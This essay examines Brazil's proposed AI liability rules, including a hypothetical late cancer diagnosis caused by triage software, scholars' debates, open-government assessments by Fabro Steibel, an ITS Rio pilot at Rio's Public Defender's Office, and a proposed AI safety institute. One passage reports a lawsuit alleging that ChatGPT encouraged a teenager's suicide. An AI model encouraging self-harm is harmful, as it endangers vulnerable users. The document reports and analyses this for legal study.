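Much therefore depends on the Consumer Code, which imposes strict liability for defective services as well as products. Doctors and other independent professionals, however, are personally liable only if they were at fault.

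### A late diagnosis under both versions

Suppose a private hospital buys software that sorts mammograms by urgency. The software puts one woman's scan near the bottom of the list. By the time a radiologist reaches it four months later, the cancer has spread. The software company built the product on another firm's foundation model.

Under the draft's article 27, the software would be high-risk because the bill put health care on its list of high-risk uses. The hospital, as operator, and the software company, as supplier, would be strictly liable. The woman would have to prove her injury and its connection with the late reading, but not that anyone was careless. If a court put her loss at R$300,000 and attributed two-thirds to the software and a third to the hospital's slow queue, the company would owe R$200,000 and the hospital R$100,000.

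But she is also the hospital's customer, and both versions keep consumer cases under the Consumer Code, which also lets her claim for a defective product or service without proving fault. The Code makes each company that shares responsibility for an injury liable for the whole sum, so she could collect all R$300,000 from the hospital and leave it to recover the software company's share. The Senate's rewrite therefore changes little for her. It may even help, because article 37 is not limited to fault, so a judge could require the companies to prove that the software did not cause the delay.

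The hospital's best defence would probably be to blame the radiologist. Brazilian courts generally make a hospital pay for a doctor's mistake only if the doctor was at fault, so the woman's case would be harder to win if the court treated the delay as a medical error. Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, argued at the 2023 hearing that it was senseless to hold a system that reads medical images liable, because it only makes suggestions to a doctor. He and Rollo both compared AI to a knife, whose maker isn't liable when someone uses it to stab a person.

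The comparison works for someone who misuses a working system but not for a faulty system, since a knife maker has to pay if the blade snaps off and cuts the cook. Rollo had described a Brazilian start-up whose system reads test results to speed up breast cancer treatment, and said that it carried "zero risk". But a system that can move a patient up the queue can also delay one, and a doctor can't correct a suggestion about a scan that the software has kept out of sight for four months.

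The Senate's rewrite matters more to people who are not consumers. Suppose the same hospital uses AI to screen applicants for nursing jobs and the system wrongly rejects a qualified nurse. Recruitment was also on the draft's high-risk list, so the hospital would have been strictly liable. Under the Senate's text, the Civil Code applies. One judge might call the screening a risky activity, while another might require the nurse to show that the hospital was negligent. In the second case, Article 37 might move the burden of proof to the hospital, which could still win by proving it had tested the system properly.

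Souza's complaint about the two roles could affect the woman's case if the fault lay in the foundation model. A law that gave the model's developer a separate role could let her sue a third company, or it could exempt the developer and leave the other two to pay. Souza does not say in his testimony which he would choose. The insurance he and his co-authors suggested in 2018 would make a clearer difference if it worked like DPVAT, because the insurer would pay her first and the companies could argue about the radiologist, the queue and the model afterwards.

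### Mulholland's case for special rules

Mulholland argues that the Senate's articles mostly state the obvious, because the Civil Code and the Consumer Code would apply to AI anyway. She thinks the rewrite weakens the protection of victims and serves companies that oppose stricter liability. Her argument is strong in the nurse's example. Judges will have to work out the rules case by case and may contradict each other.

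Mulholland gives a São Paulo case as an example. A professional announcer complained that an advertising campaign had used his voice without permission, and the first judge dismissed the claim because the voice came from AI software. In October 2024 an appeal court annulled that decision and ordered an expert to compare the voices. She sees the court as filling a gap that Congress should have filled. But the court corrected a bad decision using general law, so the case also supports her opponents.

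She would like the law to deal with what she calls algorithmic causation. A victim often cannot show how a system reached its output, so a court would ask how likely that kind of system was to cause that kind of harm, whether the companies could have foreseen it, and how much each company contributed. This would help the nurse, who can't see how the hospital's software scored her.

It would help less in her other main example, a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Mulholland stresses that chatbots generate their words partly by chance, but a record of the conversation shows which words ChatGPT produced. It is harder to determine how far those words contributed to the death, and courts face a similar question when a person encourages a suicide.

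Her argument about prevention is weaker than it looks. She thinks the draft pushed companies to assess risks and keep records so that they could avoid or reduce their liability. This is true of presumed fault, where good records help a company prove it was careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, and it saves money only by causing less harm. The bill also still requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, regardless of its liability articles.

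Mulholland calls article 37 the most significant innovation in the Senate's text but describes reversing the burden of proof as only a possibility. The wording she quotes is firmer, since the judge "will" reverse it once either condition is met. She is right that the article doesn't explain how difficult the proof must be. Victims who can afford technical experts may find it easier to persuade a judge.

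She also contrasts Brazil with the EU, whose AI Act sorts systems by risk. The Act's risk levels don't determine who compensates a victim, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate law on AI liability. Europe relies mainly on national law and a revised directive on defective products, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The Consumer Code and article 37 together would have a fairly similar effect in Brazil.

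In 2022, according to the Senado Federal record, Mulholland told the jurists that using Brazil's existing liability rules was the most suitable option, and that strict liability should be the general rule for AI. Schreiber said much the same, and added that a single regime for every use of AI would be as mistaken as a single regime for all of medicine. Their approach depends on judges reading the Civil Code as they do, and by 2026 Mulholland no longer wanted to rely on that.

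Souza's remark that not every technology needs a new law sounds closer to Schreiber than to Mulholland's later view, but it was about regulation in general and doesn't rule out strict liability for hospital software. He and Mulholland agree that an AI product has more makers than the draft recognised. She would have each maker pay according to its contribution, as the draft did. That is fair to the companies, but the woman with the late diagnosis might not be fully compensated if one of them is bankrupt or beyond the reach of a Brazilian court.

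## Fabro Steibel on open government and AI in public services

Steibel's main signed work on how governments deal with citizens is his assessments of Brazil for the Open Government Partnership. ITS Rio has applied similar ideas to AI in a trial at the Rio de Janeiro Public Defender's Office and in a proposal for a national AI safety institute. ITS Rio published both under its own name, so they are evidence of its views and only indirect evidence of Steibel's.

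### How the partnership works

Brazil and seven other countries launched the partnership in 2011. Each member government works with civil-society groups to draw up an action plan of specific commitments, such as building a public register of land ownership. By November 2024 Brazil had produced six plans with 130 commitments, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Brazil’s Open Government Journey*. The current plan, which runs from 2023 to 2027, has only eight.

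An outside researcher then assesses the plan in two stages, which Open Government Partnership's *Brazil Transitional Results Report 2018–2021* (2024) distinguishes. In a design report, the researcher judges whether each commitment can be verified, whether it is relevant to open government, and how much it would change if the government carried it out. In a results report, written at the end, the researcher examines what the government did.

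### Steibel's report on the 2018–2020 plan

Steibel (2020) assessed the design of Brazil's fourth plan in *Brazil Design Report 2018−2020*. He thought the government had consulted well but promised too little.

The partnership rates how much say a government gives people over its plan. At the lowest level, the government only informs them about the plan. At the next two levels, it takes their comments, then also explains what it did with them. At the second-highest level, "collaborate", it lets them help set the agenda in a continuing dialogue, and at the highest it lets them make the decision. Steibel put Brazil at "collaborate". Participants in an online vote had cast 2,002 votes to choose four of the plan's themes, and the government had chosen another four. Officials and civil-society groups then wrote the commitments together in 22 workshops with 105 people from 88 institutions.

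Steibel judged that four of the eleven resulting commitments could bring moderate change, six only minor change, and none transformative change. He recommended involving a wider range of participants and making more ambitious commitments, each with a clear strategy for reaching a stated result.

The government completed about 72% of these commitments fully or substantially. Open Government Partnership's *Brazil Results Report 2021–2023* (2024) gives lower figures for the previous plan (62.5%) and the next one (66.7%), so the plan that Steibel found unambitious had the best completion rate of the three. A government can complete most of its commitments by choosing easy ones, which is a good reason to judge a plan's ambition separately from its completion rate.

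Steibel was, however, too quick to call the political situation stable. Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency while the plan was new, and Steibel found no evidence that this had brought major changes for open government. He noted that the new government had closed or suspended several councils through which citizens took part in policy. The partnership's 2024 report refers to "participatory deficiencies" around the fourth and fifth plans. The two reports don't directly contradict each other, because Steibel had mostly examined the drafting, which took place in 2018, before Bolsonaro took office.

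Steibel also studied online consultation in his postdoctoral research at the Fluminense Federal University, according to the Open Government Partnership's short biography, *Fabro Steibel*. His 2020 report suggests one limit of such consultations, since thousands of votes on the themes did not produce ambitious commitments.

### What the same approach would ask of public AI

None of the eleven commitments concerned AI, so applying Steibel's approach to AI in public services requires an inference. The inference is fairly easy because his report covers what a government publishes, who takes part in its decisions and who checks the outcome.

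Even finding out which AI systems the government uses has been hard. For *Governance Recommendations* (Sakai, Galdino and Burg, 2021), the campaign group Transparência Brasil sent a survey to 319 federal bodies, filed freedom-of-information requests and wrote a program to search government websites. As of February 2021, it had found 44 AI tools, 28 of which made decisions or helped officials make them. The number today is probably much higher. ITS Rio was one of twelve organisations that contributed to the work.

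One of the tools, at the Federal University of Santa Maria, analysed which students were likely to drop out. Sakai and colleagues worried that a university might refuse grants to students with a high predicted risk, who would then drop out for lack of money and make the prediction look correct. Under Steibel's approach, the university would publish the tool's purpose and the data it uses. Students would help decide whether a score may affect a grant. An outside researcher would examine the plan before the tool was used and later check whether fewer students had left.

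The e-Governance Conference's 2024 speaker biography, *Fabro Steibel*, lists him as a member of the National Data Protection Council. The council advises the authority that would supervise AI under Bill 2338.

### The Public Defender's Office trial

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. In Rio de Janeiro, many of their clients sue for medicines or treatment that the public health system has not provided. In July 2022, ITS Rio, the state's Public Defender's Office and the German consulate began a project to see how AI could help with these cases. ITS Rio's *Modelo de Desenvolvimento de IA para o ecossistema de Justiça Brasileiro* (2023), a guide for other public bodies, describes the project.

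They used an "operational sandbox", a controlled setting for testing a technology before an organisation depends on it. The guide compares it to a chain of shops trying a new payment system in one branch. A regulatory sandbox instead tests how rules work for a new product, and a regulator has to take part.

A committee guided the work, with members from the Defender's Office, two non-profits (PretaLab and a health policy institute), and the public health foundation Fiocruz with its national school of public health. After some training in AI, they drew up eight questions that a system might answer, and the Defender's Office helped rank them. The most important was which medicines and treatments people ask for most often. To answer it, software would have had to read the petitions that start each lawsuit, which were stored as PDFs in many different layouts. The committee settled for the second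 question, whether the defendants were public or private bodies, because the office's database already held most of the answer.

The data came from Verde, the office's case-management system. The team took 13,812 entries from health cases, each for a person or organisation involved in a lawsuit, and used tax registration numbers to tell what kind of body each defendant was.

| Type of organisation sued | Share |
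|---|---|
| Municipal public body | about 56% |
| State public body | about 39% |
| Private company | about 2.6% |
| Not recorded | about 2.6% |

Public bodies therefore made up 94.8% of the organisations sued. ITS Rio's *AI Development Model for the Brazilian Justice Ecosystem*, an English summary, puts the figure at over 97% because it leaves out the defendants whose type Verde did not record. Both figures are shares of defendants, not lawsuits. About three-quarters of the lawsuits had two defendants, and a patient who sued both the city and the state would appear in two rows.

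These results are counts that an ordinary database query could produce. They are also unsurprising in a country where cities run most local health services, as ITS Rio's summary acknowledges. The more ambitious part, software that reads petitions and picks out the medicine requested, was proposed for later. The English summary does mention screening cases for a list of 7,000 medicines, but not how accurate the screening was.

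The defenders couldn't learn from the trial whether most patients were suing for drugs on the national list of essential medicines. If they are, the city has failed to supply something it already has to provide, and the defenders could press it to fix its purchasing. If the drugs are not on the list, the dispute is about what the public system should cover.

The project showed the office how poor its records were. On average, 42.1% of the cells in the tables were empty, and 53 of the 113 variables had too many gaps to use. ITS Rio left the office a data dictionary and scripts for extracting data without personal details, both of which any later AI project there would need. The guide reports no effect on how quickly patients got their medicines, and it says six months was too short to study how such a tool changes the defenders' work.

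### The safeguards

Anonymisation was the main safeguard. The team had to find every table that might contain personal data before anyone could extract the data. This took longer than planned, partly because a federal university runs most of the office's computing and had to take part.

The committee also assessed the risks before the team built anything. It saw that a tool based on lawsuits would show what people sue for, which may differ from what they most need. Someone who has never heard of the Defender's Office doesn't appear in Verde. The committee therefore wanted a warning with the results, and staff who could explain the difference to health officials.

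The committee put human oversight in the second tier, and the guide does not list transparency among the committee's priorities. These priorities are defensible for a program that counts defendants, but an office that copies this model for a tool that advises defenders which patients' cases to take first should not copy them. When the country's public defenders later consulted on a national AI strategy, Data Privacy Brasil's *Estratégia de Implantação da Inteligência Artificial pelas Defensorias Públicas do Brasil* (2025) asked them to include explanations of the data and of how they introduce the technology.

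The committee would rank high on the partnership's ladder because it helped choose the question. But the guide lists no patients among the committee's members, and specialists spoke for the people whose lawsuits supplied the data. Although the committee wanted a test with the community, the guide reports only that the committee and the Defender's Office approved the results.

### When citizens cannot act on what they learn

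Critics of open government doubt that publishing information changes much. *The Open Government Partnership*, an academic article, concludes that the governments of Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom all used the partnership as a "smoke screen" to distract from corruption and secrecy. Cançado (2020), in a University of Brasília thesis based partly on interviews with officials and civil-society groups, found that the partnership's results in Brazil fell short of its potential, though his interviewees thought it had encouraged a culture of openness.

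Steibel's findings partly support the critics, because they suggest that a government can consult 88 institutions properly and still promise little. His report doesn't answer the "smoke screen" charge directly, but some of its recommendations are relevant to it. One commitment concerned repairs after the 2015 collapse of a mining dam near Mariana, which killed 19 people. Steibel suggested expanding this commitment to include local offices that would help residents monitor the repairs, and tools that would let them follow the budget.

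The same idea would help with AI. A family that has dropped down a housing list because of a software score needs somebody who can explain the score and an official who can correct it. A technical description of the model would be of little use to them. Under the principles that ITS Rio's guide takes from UNESCO, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and appeal to a person with the power to change it.

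Steibel's report describes a 2019 decree that let more officials classify documents as secret. Civil-society groups objected, Congress voted against the decree, and the president revoked it. Publicity worked because Congress could act on it. The partnership's researcher can only publish a critical report, and an outside assessor of public AI would be in the same position unless a regulator or court acted on the findings.

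### The proposed AI Safety and Opportunities Institute

ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025) proposes a national institute that would be another adviser. ITS Rio prepared the report with support from the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a foreign-policy think tank. Celina Bottino, ITS Rio's projects director, announced it to colleagues abroad.

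Microsoft paid for part of the report, and so for some of ITS Rio's recent work on AI, according to the full text published by CEBRI. The funding is relevant because the report recommends a body with no power to regulate companies like Microsoft. The recommendation is not unusual, though, since most existing public AI safety institutes also lack such powers.

The new institute would have three functions:

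- **Research:** testing AI systems and studying both their risks and their possible benefits.
- **Guidance:** publishing technical guidelines and test methods that companies and public bodies could choose to follow.
- **Cooperation:** connecting Brazilian organisations with each other and with similar institutes abroad.

Specialists from several sectors would lead the institute, so that neither the government nor industry could control it alone. To save money, it would adapt existing test methods where possible. If a city wanted to buy software that ranks families for housing, for example, the institute could recommend a test for bias, but it couldn't make the city run the test or publish the result.

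"Opportunities" is in the name because ITS Rio thinks the first institutes, starting with the British one in 2023, concentrated too much on safety. ITS Rio cites the Paris summit of February 2025, where governments talked more about investment and competitiveness. The summit is evidence that the political mood had changed, but not that the risks had become smaller. An institute with both aims may also be slow to publish bad news about AI, because it promotes AI's use.

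The report also describes other difficulties. Boards that represent many sectors tend to decide slowly. Officials would find it harder to take part formally in an independent centre, while a government-run one would struggle to raise money from outside the state. The proposed centre might also duplicate existing work. Inmetro, the national standards institute, already has an AI centre, and the Brazilian AI Plan provides for a national centre on algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI.

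ITS Rio discussed a draft in two closed meetings in early 2025. More than 40 members of an international network of research centres attended the first, in Paris. The second brought together more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government and the rest from companies and universities. Some of the advice went against the design. Participants wanted a proper link to a government body, and suggested that the proposed institute keep to safety and to "red lines" such as bans on mass surveillance. Others thought the institute could build on Inmetro's existing structure, which would cost less but make the institute less independent.

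The report says that open government often stops at informing and consulting people, and that effective participation needs at least collaboration. Steibel used the same scale in his 2020 assessment. The proposal does not yet meet that standard, because the report lists no civil-society groups at the Brazilian meeting. ITS Rio calls the document a starting point, open to public consultation, so it could still invite these groups.
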